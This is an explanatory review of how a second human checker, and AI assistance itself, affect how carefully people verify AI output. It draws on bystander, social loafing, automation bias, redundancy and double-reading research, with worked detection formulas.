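# Does a human partner make people check AI output more carefully? Diffusion of responsibility in human-AI work

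## The question and the psychology behind it

In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less obliged to act when someone else could act too. Psychologists first studied it in emergencies, but it is also relevant to checking AI output. AI systems now write reports, code and analyses that a person must verify before anyone relies on them, and an obvious safeguard is to have two people verify them instead of one.

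Suppose an AI system drafts a report on last year's flood claims for an analyst at an insurance firm. On Monday, she is the only person who will read the draft before it goes to the client. She opens the cited sources, recomputes two totals from the raw claims data and finds that one figure comes from the wrong year. On Thursday, she gets a similar draft, but this time she knows a colleague will check it too.

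One prediction is that her checking effort will fall on Thursday, because she expects her colleague to catch what she misses and to share the blame if an error reaches the client. (Checking effort means what a person does to verify an AI output, such as opening the source, inspecting raw data or spending time on it.) The opposite prediction is that she will check harder, because her colleague may find an error she missed and she doesn't want to look careless. Decades of experiments support each prediction, though most of them didn't involve AI.

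### Diffusion of responsibility

Darley and Latané (1968) ran the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They wanted to explain why 38 neighbours had reportedly witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without calling the police. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, points out that later researchers have questioned that story. In the experiment, a student at New York University sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, expecting to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The experimenter said that he would not be listening. All the other students' voices were recordings. One of these students mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. About two minutes into that turn, his microphone went silent. Only one microphone worked at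 a time, so the participant could not know what the others were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the participant believed could hear the seizure.

| Other bystanders she believed were listening | Participants | Reported the seizure before the microphone went silent | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

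Every participant who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Among those who believed that four others were listening, 38% had not reported it when the experimenters ended the trial at six minutes.

Darley and Latané gave three reasons why other listeners might have this effect. First, the listeners share the pressure to help, which would otherwise fall on one person. Second, they share any blame for doing nothing. Third, because they can't see one another, each can suppose that somebody has already gone for help. The third reason fits the analyst fairly well, because she will seldom know how closely her colleague reads.

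Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané concluded that they were still torn about what to do rather than indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected their own behaviour, although the table shows that it did. Reviewers' answers about whether a second reader changes how they work are likely to be equally unreliable.

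The effect has held up over many experiments, though its size varies. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew one another. In an office, the lack of danger would favour a larger effect, but colleagues' familiarity with one another would favour a smaller one. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much less carefully an analyst will check work when a colleague is also responsible for it.

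### Social loafing

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) named it in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. In their first experiment, students in groups of six clapped and cheered as loudly as they could, alone or with others. Pairs produced 71% of the sum of their members' solo sound, and groups of six produced 40%.

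Those figures could reflect poor coordination as well as reduced effort, because people who shout together shout out of step and in different directions, and their sound waves partly cancel. So Latané and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants wore blindfolds and headphones that played loud shouting, so that they could not hear themselves or anyone else. On some trials, the experimenters used a separate headphone track to make one man believe that others would shout with him when he was shouting alone. Poor coordination could not affect those trials, so any drop in volume had to come from reduced effort. Men produced 82% of their solo output when they believed one other person was shouting and 74% when they believed five others were. In real groups, the corresponding figures were 66% and 36%. Reduced effort therefore accounted for roughly half of what the groups lost.

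Latané and colleagues considered several explanations, and the one most relevant to checking concerns identifiability, or how well others can see and judge each person's contribution. When a microphone records only the group's total noise, nobody can be credited for shouting hard or blamed for holding back. If a group of *n* people divides the reward for its total output equally, each member gets only 1/*n* of what their extra effort earns, so the incentive to work shrinks as the group grows.

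Steven Karau and Kipling Williams widened this into a general account in 1993, in a meta-analysis of 78 studies. They argued that people work hard in a group to the degree that they expect their own effort to lead to an outcome they value, so effort falls when it seems unlikely to change the group's result or when the result brings them nothing they care about. Later research fits this account. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the evidence and lists conditions that make loafing worse: nobody can evaluate the individual, the partner is good at the task, and the members' contributions duplicate each other. A routine second check can easily meet all of these. Duplication matters especially because an error that two people find counts only once, unlike their shouts, which add up.

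Diffusion of responsibility is easy to confuse with social loafing, and Latané and colleagues list the inaction of bystanders as a case of loafing. Diffusion of responsibility is a feeling of lessened obligation, which researchers have to infer or ask about, while social loafing is a drop in effort, which they can measure by comparing the same task done alone and in company. An analyst may feel fully responsible for a report and still open fewer sources because she thinks her colleague will find the same errors. Or she may feel that the report is mostly her colleague's problem but check it thoroughly out of habit. Even the seizure experiment recorded only who left the room and when. Darley and Latané plausibly explained those times by a divided sense of responsibility, but they did not observe it directly.

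### Why a partner can make people work harder

The presence of other people can also have the opposite effect and improve performance, which is called social facilitation. Research on it is older still, and Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2016), in *Social Facilitation*, trace it back to the 1890s. The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of others makes people more likely to give their dominant response, the one that comes most readily to them. This improves performance on simple or well-practised tasks, where that response is usually right, and harms it on difficult tasks, where it is often wrong.

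Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social facilitation*, pooled 241 studies of nearly 24,000 people and found that the presence of others had a small effect, explaining between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in a typical experiment. People worked faster on simple tasks in company, and more slowly and less accurately on complex ones. Checking an AI-written report involves both simple tasks, such as comparing a date with its source, and complex ones, such as noticing that the draft never considers a rival explanation for the rise in claims. On Zajonc's account, a colleague at the next desk might make the analyst worse at the complex ones.

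Expecting to be judged also affects how well people perform. In 1987 Stephen Harkins separated this effect from the effect of having company. He had people do the same task alone or beside another person, and led half of each group to believe that nobody could evaluate their performance. One was a vigilance task, which is closer to checking than shouting is. People did better when they had company and also when someone could evaluate them. But Seitchik and colleagues warn that a neighbour doing the same task also gives the experimenter a standard of comparison, so the pressure of evaluation was probably not equal in the solo and paired conditions. They also point out that in 96 of the 241 older studies that Bond and Titus pooled, the experimenter was in the room with the participant who was supposedly alone.

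The same problem arises at work. On Monday the analyst had no colleague checking after her, but a client might have spotted the wrong figure, and her manager would then have heard about it. The effect of adding a second checker depends on how much scrutiny she already faced and on what the colleague sees. If he learns which errors she missed, he can judge her for them, but if people see only a finished report with two names on it, she can avoid blame for what she missed.

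Effort may also depend on how able people think their partner is. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation*, tested the social compensation hypothesis, which holds that people work harder in a group than alone when they care about the task and expect their co-workers to do badly at it. This follows from the same reasoning about effort and outcomes, because a person's own effort affects the result much more when their partner is weak than when their partner is excellent. The analyst's opinion of her colleague may therefore matter as much as having one, even if that opinion is wrong.

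### Automation bias

A person who checks AI output is also dealing with a machine that is usually right. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types (Skitka, in *Automation*).

An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a tenant asks an AI assistant to list the risky clauses in a lease, the list leaves out an automatic renewal, and he signs without noticing it. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong automated recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a shop assistant refuses a refund because the store's AI system marks the purchase as too old, although the receipt in her hand shows the customer bought the item last week.

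Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more loosely, for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. One of their examples is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The software was not AI, but people made a commission error on a very large scale by accepting its figures despite substantial evidence against them.

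Automation bias complicates the question about partners, because two people can share it. If the analyst and her colleague both look only where the AI system has flagged a doubt, they will miss the same unflagged errors, even if both are conscientious.

### Three ways to arrange two checkers

Two people can divide a check in several ways, and the psychological forces differ between them.

In parallel checking, two people check the same output at the same time without discussing it. The participants in the seizure experiment believed they were in a similar position, in which everyone heard the seizure at the same time and nobody knew how the others were responding.

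In sequential checking, one person checks after another. Cymek's examples are a nurse who recalculates a drug dose that a colleague has already worked out, and two radiologists who read the same mammogram. The check is blinded if the second person cannot see the first one's findings. Order matters because the analyst on Thursday, who goes first, knows that someone will check after her, while her colleague knows that someone has already been through the draft. If the check is not blinded, he can also see what she marked, which may tempt him to look only at the marks.

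In a joint decision, two or more people discuss an AI recommendation and settle on one answer. Discussion lets them correct each other, but it also lets a confident person sway a hesitant one, so a partner can change more than how much effort someone makes.

### Individual and joint detection

Whether the analyst checks less on Thursday is a separate question from whether the client receives a report with fewer errors. Individual detection is the share of AI errors that one person catches, and joint detection is the share caught by at least one member of a pair.

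Darley and Latané made the same distinction in 1968, when they asked whether the victim, as opposed to each bystander, was worse off with more people listening. He was at first. By 45 seconds, a single bystander would have helped him about half the time, and a group of five not at all. The difference later vanished because each person's greater reluctance in a larger group almost exactly offset the advantage of having more people who could help. If each bystander acts independently, the percentages in the table imply that at least one person would have reported the seizure before the microphone went silent in 85% of cases with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five.

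Outside the laboratory, someone seems more likely to intervene in a conflict when more bystanders are present. Philpot and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, with an average of about 16 bystanders. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1. The footage cannot show whether each person would have been more likely to step in alone. A street fight is also much easier to notice than a wrong number in a table.

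Two people can catch more errors than one even if having a partner makes each less careful, because an error gets through only when both miss it. In an example that Cymek uses, one person catches 70% of errors, and adding an equally good, fully independent checker raises the total to 91%. If having a partner makes both of them lazier, so that each catches only 60%, the pair still catches 84%. This advantage depends on the two people missing different errors. The second reader adds nothing if a fluent paragraph leads both to overlook the same ones.

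## How much a second checker can add

If two people each catch a share p of the errors in an AI draft, and their misses are independent, an error gets past both with probability (1 − p)². Together they therefore catch 1 − (1 − p)² of the errors. With p = 0.70, this gives the 0.91 in Cymek's example. The second person adds p(1 − p), or 21 percentage points in this example. That gain peaks at 25 points, when each person catches half the errors, and shrinks to about 5 points when each catches 95%, because the first person leaves few errors to find.

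### How far each person's care can fall

Suppose one person working alone catches a share p of the errors, and having a partner lowers each person's share to x. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − (1 − x)², which equals p when x = 1 − √(1 − p). For p = 0.70, x is about 0.45. On Thursday the analyst and her colleague could therefore each miss 55% of the errors, and the client would still get a report no worse than Monday's, when the analyst worked alone and missed 30%.

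Checking effort is harder to interpret than detection, because someone who opens a third fewer sources does not necessarily catch a third fewer errors. But effort can fall far enough to cancel most of the gain from adding a second checker. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) found that pairs overseeing a simulated chemical plant did not together check significantly more of its automated decisions than one person did.

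### When both people miss the same errors

The formula above assumes that misses are independent, but they rarely are. Let q be the share of errors that each person misses, and let ρ be the correlation between the two people's misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same errors. Both people then miss a share q² + ρq(1 − q). With q = 0.30 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, so joint detection is 0.805 instead of 0.91. The second person now adds q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain, and a smaller drop in each person's care is enough to cancel it.

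| One person's detection | Pair's detection, ρ = 0 | Pair's detection, ρ = 0.5 | Break-even for each member, ρ = 0 | Break-even for each member, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 29% | 38% |
| 70% | 91% | 81% | 45% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 68% | 83% |

Two people's misses can correlate even if they never meet, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the errors in a draft are easy and half are hard, and each person catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each person catches 70% overall, but the pair catches only 85%, because nearly all the errors that one person misses are hard for the other too. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3.

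AI systems show this pattern strongly. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a language model each infer a teammate's hidden traits from its behaviour. The error rate was 32% for the weakest model and 11% for the strongest, but the chance that all three copies were wrong together fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. People showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

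*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 breast cancer screening mammograms, each read by two Dutch radiologists who did not share their opinions. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second added 82. Another 168 came to light before the next screening round, so the first reader caught 71% of the 866 cancers and the pair caught 81%. If both readers had been as good as the first and their misses had been independent, they would have caught 92%. The shortfall implies a correlation of about 0.54 between their misses. This may be too high, because some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the images but still count as missed by both readers.

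An earlier Dutch study suggests that having different kinds of readers helps. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, found that a single radiologist caught 63.9% of cancers. Adding a second radiologist, who could see the first one's opinion but tried not to look, raised this to 68.8%. Adding two radiographers from the screening units instead raised it to 75.2%. The comparison is imperfect because it sets two extra people against one, and because the radiologists did not know what the radiographers had decided. But a very small pretest in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) suggests the same. Three people read a software specification containing errors planted so that detection could be scored. All three noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a security hole.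 The other two, both clinical psychologists, would have caught no more of the security problems as a pair than either would alone.

AI-written text could plausibly make two checkers more likely to miss the same errors. A human author who is unsure of a figure often writes an awkward or hedged sentence, which prompts a careful reader to look it up. An AI draft can present right and wrong figures with the same polish, so both checkers lack that cue. Readers found AI text easier to read in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), judging the human-written text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) links students' trouble in spotting AI errors to the confident style of the answers, and suggests that students catch obvious errors on familiar subjects but miss subtle ones on unfamiliar subjects. Neither study measured whether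 two people checking the same draft missed the same errors, so it is still an inference that fluent text leads to shared misses.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed cancer cases, and one group had AI help on the first 15. On the next 15, without help, that group made fewer errors in common than a control group, with a common-error score of 18.4 against 31.9. But the AI was in effect training them, not writing text for them to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared criticisms of the same scientific papers and found that those from two human reviewers matched in 3.4% of cases, against 20.9% for two different AI models. But a paper offers many things to criticise, so reviewers who seldom make the same point could still overlook the same wrong number.

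### Can adding people make checking worse?

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that adding redundancy can make a system less safe. He was writing about guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hiring more of them seemed the obvious response. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons. The first is the common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component. An extra jet engine may keep a plane in the air, but it may also catch fire and destroy the others. The second is social shirking, his name for the loafing that diffusion of responsibility can cause. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An insurance firm would be overcompensating if it hired a second checker and then let its AI system draft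 reports on claims the firm had previously thought too complicated for the system.

Sagan also calculated the effect of shirking, as Bunn (2004) describes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. The calculation assumes that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn's reply changes only the second assumption, so that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The two versions give the following results for teams of up to six.

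| People | Each person, losing 15 points per addition | Team | Each person, multiplied by 0.85 per addition | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, two people do better than one. His warning applies to larger teams, and it depends heavily on how each person's effectiveness falls as the team grows. Bunn finds a multiplicative loss more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that individual effectiveness drops to zero after a handful of hires. He also notes that nobody had public data on the size of the loss.

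Both versions assume that people fail independently, and for a pair this assumption matters more than which version is used. Two people who each detect 75% of errors catch 84% between them if their misses correlate at 0.5. They also catch 84% if their misses stay independent but each person's detection rate falls by 15 percentage points. If both happen, they catch 72%, which is less than the 75% one person catches alone.

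Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated how each of Sagan's three mechanisms affects a security force. When some guards secretly worked for the attackers, a common-mode error, security fell as the force grew. Shirking mainly wasted resources and made the effect of those errors worse. In document checking, the nearest equivalent to such a guard may be a second reader who can edit the draft, and so add new mistakes, after everyone else has finished.

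### A free-rider model

Sagan simply assumed that each person would become less reliable. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derived the loss from people's incentives. In this model, n identical people check independently for an error, and if all of them miss it, each one suffers a punishment B. Each person chooses a miss rate m. A lower m takes more effort, at a cost c(m) that climbs ever more steeply as m approaches zero. If π is the probability that there is an error at all, each person tries to minimise

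π × (everyone's miss rates multiplied together) × B + c(m).

One person's care makes a difference only when all the others have missed the error. That becomes less likely as the team grows, so everyone chooses to check less.

Whether the whole team also misses more depends on how quickly the effort of checking rises as people take more care. Cheng shows that extra people help only if the elasticity of the marginal cost is above 1, meaning that when a person's miss rate m falls by 1%, the effort needed for a little more care rises by more than 1%. If the elasticity is exactly 1, halving one's miss rate always takes the same effort, whether from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, and teams of every size catch the same share of errors. For example, if a person alone misses 30% of errors, each member of a pair will miss 55%, and the pair will miss 30%, which is the break-even point worked out earlier.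 If each further halving takes more effort than the last, the pair does better than one person, and if it takes less, the pair does worse. The first case seems more likely for checking a report, since the errors that survive two readings are usually the hard ones.

The checkers in Cheng's model are punished only when the whole team fails, and they get neither credit nor blame for what they find individually, so the model leaves out identifiability. They also know how many others are checking and can work out how careful those others will be. Cheng proves that free-riding could cancel the benefit of a second checker, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

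### False alarms add up too

Checkers also flag statements that are right. If each person wrongly flags a share f of the correct statements, independently of the other, and a flag from either person counts, then the pair wrongly flags a share 1 − (1 − f)², which is almost 2f when f is small. In a report with 200 correct statements and f = 2%, the expected number of false alarms rises from 4 to about 8. Each false alarm takes time to resolve, and it can also lead someone to replace a correct figure, which is a case of under-reliance (rejecting AI output that is right).

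A second checker can increase false alarms. In Cymek's experiment with blinded sequential checking, pairs raised an average of 3.00 false alarms over 320 images, against 1.60 for people working alone. In the Dutch screening programme, Coolen and colleagues found that the second reader raised the number of healthy women called back from 2,312 to 2,842. These 530 women were among 612 extra women the second reader recalled.

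These totals rise because one person's flag is enough to trigger action. Two readers can instead settle their disagreements before acting. *Screening mammography* describes a programme of 54,808 women in which readers did this. The first reader found cancer in 0.68% of the women and raised a false alarm for 2.85%. After the two readers agreed on the results, detection rose to 0.78% and false alarms fell to 2.35%. Comparing how much one checker and two detect is therefore incomplete without the false alarm rates and the rule for handling disagreements.

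### Nominal pairs

To learn whether having a partner changes how people check, an experimenter has to estimate what two people would catch if each worked alone. The formula 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the average share of errors one person catches alone, usually gives too high a figure because it ignores that people tend to miss the same errors. A better baseline is the nominal pair, which combines the results of two people who worked alone.

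Suppose that 20 people check the same AI report alone, and 8 of them catch a planted error. They can form 190 pairs. In 66 of those pairs neither member caught the error, so nominal pairs catch it 65% of the time. The experimenter repeats this for every planted error and averages the results. Using every pair avoids relying on one arbitrary way of matching people up.

This baseline already accounts for some errors being hard for everyone. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, nominal pairs would catch about 85%, while the formula predicts 91%. If real pairs also caught 85%, an experimenter who relied on the formula would conclude that they had loafed, even though having a partner had changed nothing.

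Real pairs that do better than nominal pairs must have gained something from working together. *Performance similarities predict collective benefits in dyadic and triadic joint visual search* notes that researchers have taken such a result as a sign of collaboration, such as dividing up the search area. Pairs who cannot communicate cannot arrange this, so greater effort is a likelier explanation when they beat the baseline, as Cymek's blinded pairs narrowly beat a prediction from solo scores. Real pairs that do worse than nominal pairs may have put in less effort, or their misses may have become more alike, for example because one person looked only where the other had left marks. Individual detection rates help to distinguish these explanations, because they fall when people put in less effort but need not fall when their misses become more alike.

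Experimenters can also build the baseline from the same people's solo work. In *Searching with and against each other*, each person searched for targets alone and with a partner. The researchers then paired the two partners' solo trials and used the faster time from each pair as the baseline. Differences in ability between groups cannot distort this comparison, though people who do the task twice may improve with practice or get tired.

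Researchers should also score nominal pairs on false alarms, because combining two people's solo work combines their mistakes too. *Recounting a Common Experience* studied pairs of eyewitnesses. Over two interviews, nominal pairs gave an average of 14.7 different false details, while pairs who had recalled the event together without special instructions gave 12.0. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a third interview.

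## How responsibility shifts onto the AI when one person works with it

The calculations so far start from what one person catches alone. But a person checking AI output already shares the job with a machine, and may feel less obliged to look for problems the machine could have found. Any effect of adding a colleague is in addition to this.

### People with and without an automated aid

Skitka measured the effect of an automated aid in the first of five studies for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had the aid, which announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges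 were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Individual students therefore detected about 59% of these events with the aid and 97% without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

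The aid still helped over the whole session. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), reports that people without the aid did better, but that was true of the unannounced events, not the whole session.

Afterwards, students who had used the aid rated how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings had missed more unannounced events (r = 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (r = 0.66). These correlations are sizeable but come from only 39 people. The belief that the aid made them more accurate correlated with errors almost as strongly (0.44 and 0.59), so it is hard to separate a loss of responsibility from ordinary trust in the aid.

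The correlations also can't show whether feeling less responsible caused the errors. Students who felt less responsible may have looked at the gauges less. But students answered the questions after the flights, so those who knew they had done badly may have decided that the gauges had been the aid's job. Boredom could also have produced both the errors and the feeling. Skitka varied who had the aid, which shows that the aid caused the extra misses, but she did not vary how responsible the students felt.

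The aid may simply have drawn their attention elsewhere. Alberdi et al. (2009) note that people often blame such misses on operators handing responsibility to the machine, and that designers who accept this explanation may see this as the main risk. A radar operator who looks first at the highlighted targets could miss an unmarked one while feeling fully responsible for the screen.

### Loafing on a machine

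Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, treat a person and a machine as a team. They argue that people can put in less effort when they work with a machine, as they would with a human teammate. As in Karau and Williams's account of social loafing, people try less hard when their effort seems unlikely to bring a worthwhile result.

People in groups loaf more when their individual contributions are hard to identify, but Dzindolet and colleagues assume that the contribution of someone working with a machine is usually identifiable. They expect people to loaf when working with a machine mainly because it seems more reliable than they are, which makes their own effort seem dispensable. The assumption about identifiability fits a flight simulator, which records every button press, better than it fits the insurance analyst's work, because her client can't tell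 from a finished report which of the AI system's figures she verified.

If perceived reliability matters this much, people might loaf more when working with a machine than with a colleague. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who were about to search 200 photographs for a camouflaged soldier expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors and a human helper about 46. Students later chose whether their own decisions or the helper's would determine their reward. Of those who had a human helper, 44% said they relied on themselves because they felt morally obliged to, compared with 17% of those who had a machine. People may feel that it is unfair to live off a colleague's work but not a machine's.

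Yet people often refuse a machine's help. In experiments where students saw the aid's verdict only after making their own decision, 81% of those who then learned that the aid had done far better than they had still chose to have their reward depend on their own decisions. When students saw the verdict before deciding, they erred on 27% of the photographs that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which suggests that over-reliance was the bigger problem. The analyst also reads the AI draft before forming her own view, the order that favoured over-reliance.

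### Telling physicians who is responsible

A more direct test is to change how responsibility is divided and see what people do. For *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups between December 2025 and January 2026. They analysed 96 physicians, 24 per group, after excluding nine who failed attention checks.

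Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they gave an initial diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could then revise their own. Physicians in the full-responsibility group read that they alone were accountable, while those in the equal-responsibility group read that they shared accountability with the AI system's developers. Physicians in the dynamic group saw reminders about accountability when they disagreed with the AI system. The control group received none of these messages.

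| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Initial diagnoses were about equally accurate in all four groups, so the differences arose from how the physicians used the advice. The dynamic group did better than the control group (p = 0.004), but its reminders also differed in timing. Prompting physicians to think again when they disagreed with the advice might have helped even without any mention of accountability.

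The comparison between full and equal responsibility is more informative about diffusion. Physicians who shared responsibility were right 10 percentage points less often than those with full responsibility, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 24 people and this was one of six pairwise comparisons (p = 0.047). They were also less accurate than the control group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Physicians with full responsibility were no more accurate than the control group, perhaps because physicians already assume they are responsible for their diagnoses.

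Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, and they present diffusion only as a plausible explanation. Greater agreement with the AI system does not explain the result, because the equal and dynamic groups both agreed with it more than the control group did, but accuracy rose in one and fell in the other.

### Effort and pay

People can also let an AI error through because dealing with it is tedious. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Workers typically saw a company's emissions for 2020 "according to the AI" and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, which let them plant errors of known types.

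Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures, and the other half also had to enter the correct ones. Those with the extra step made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for workers' characteristics. A drop in corrections is therefore weak evidence of poorer checking. Some workers may have spotted an error but accepted it to avoid the typing. Others may have looked for the correct figure and found that the suggested one was already correct.

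The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count. More effort does little to help workers who don't understand what would make a figure wrong.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that over-reliance can be rational. Suppose a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer oneself takes effort worth λ. If the AI system is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting the AI answer pays at least as well whenever

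P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

For example, if a person is right 80% of the time and the effort is worth a tenth of the stakes, they should accept the answers of any AI system that is right at least 70% of the time. The effort they save is worth at least as much as the accuracy they lose. A bonus of λ / P_H for each correct answer that people work out themselves can remove this gap between 70% and 80%.

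Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves and the AI system's confidence was low.

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI answer outright | Correct answers |
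|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI system was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Reliance fell sharply, but accuracy barely changed. Part of the fall was only apparent, because some people chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Such submissions made up 45% in the second group, compared with 17% without a bonus. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people tend to classify better than the AI system does.

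Beck and colleagues also tried a bonus of 75p for the most accurate 10% of workers, and it had no meaningful effect. Holstein and colleagues, by contrast, paid people for a particular choice on each image, and that choice changed. The emissions bonus rewarded accuracy over the whole task, and most workers could expect not to win it. Dzindolet and colleagues' framework predicts that such a bonus will produce little extra effort, because effort depends on the chance that success will be rewarded. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may also have been too small, or that the workers were already trying as hard as they could. The two experiments' results differ much less on accuracy, since even the better of Holstein and colleagues' schemes raised it by only one percentage point.

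### Feeling in control

Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Measuring it can help show whether people feel less responsible from the start or only make excuses later. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, people played a game in which they could lose points, sometimes with a second player present. They felt less in control when the other player was there, however many points they lost. If they had only been making excuses, the other player's presence should have made a bigger difference when they lost more points. The researchers propose that another person's presence affects the sense of agency while people are still planning and acting.

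It is less clear whether a machine does the same. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, cites evidence that the presence of a robot also lowers the sense of agency. But *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* presents an argument that the effect comes from imagining what another intentional agent might do, so a machine without intentions should not produce it. Some timing experiments suggest that people process machines' actions differently. In one experiment reviewed in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, people judged that a lever had moved earlier when a machine moved it than when they or another person did. A chatbot that explains its reasoning seems more like an intentional agent than a lever does, but it is unclear how much more.

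Studies that examine responsibility directly also conflict. In *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019), people who imagined following bad advice felt less responsible when it came from an intelligent machine than when it came from a human expert. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), people could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person.

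Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found instead that people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, people read about a bank team whose loan decisions had gone wrong, with no clear culprit. In the first study, people who imagined having an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who imagined a human teammate. The gap was between 9 and 14 points in the later studies, some of which asked about another employee's responsibility. The difference seemed to arise because people saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague.

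The AI's role may partly explain this conflict. People can defer to an adviser with expertise, but they may see an AI teammate as a tool that its human partner should have controlled. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people shifted only slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, by two to three points out of 100.

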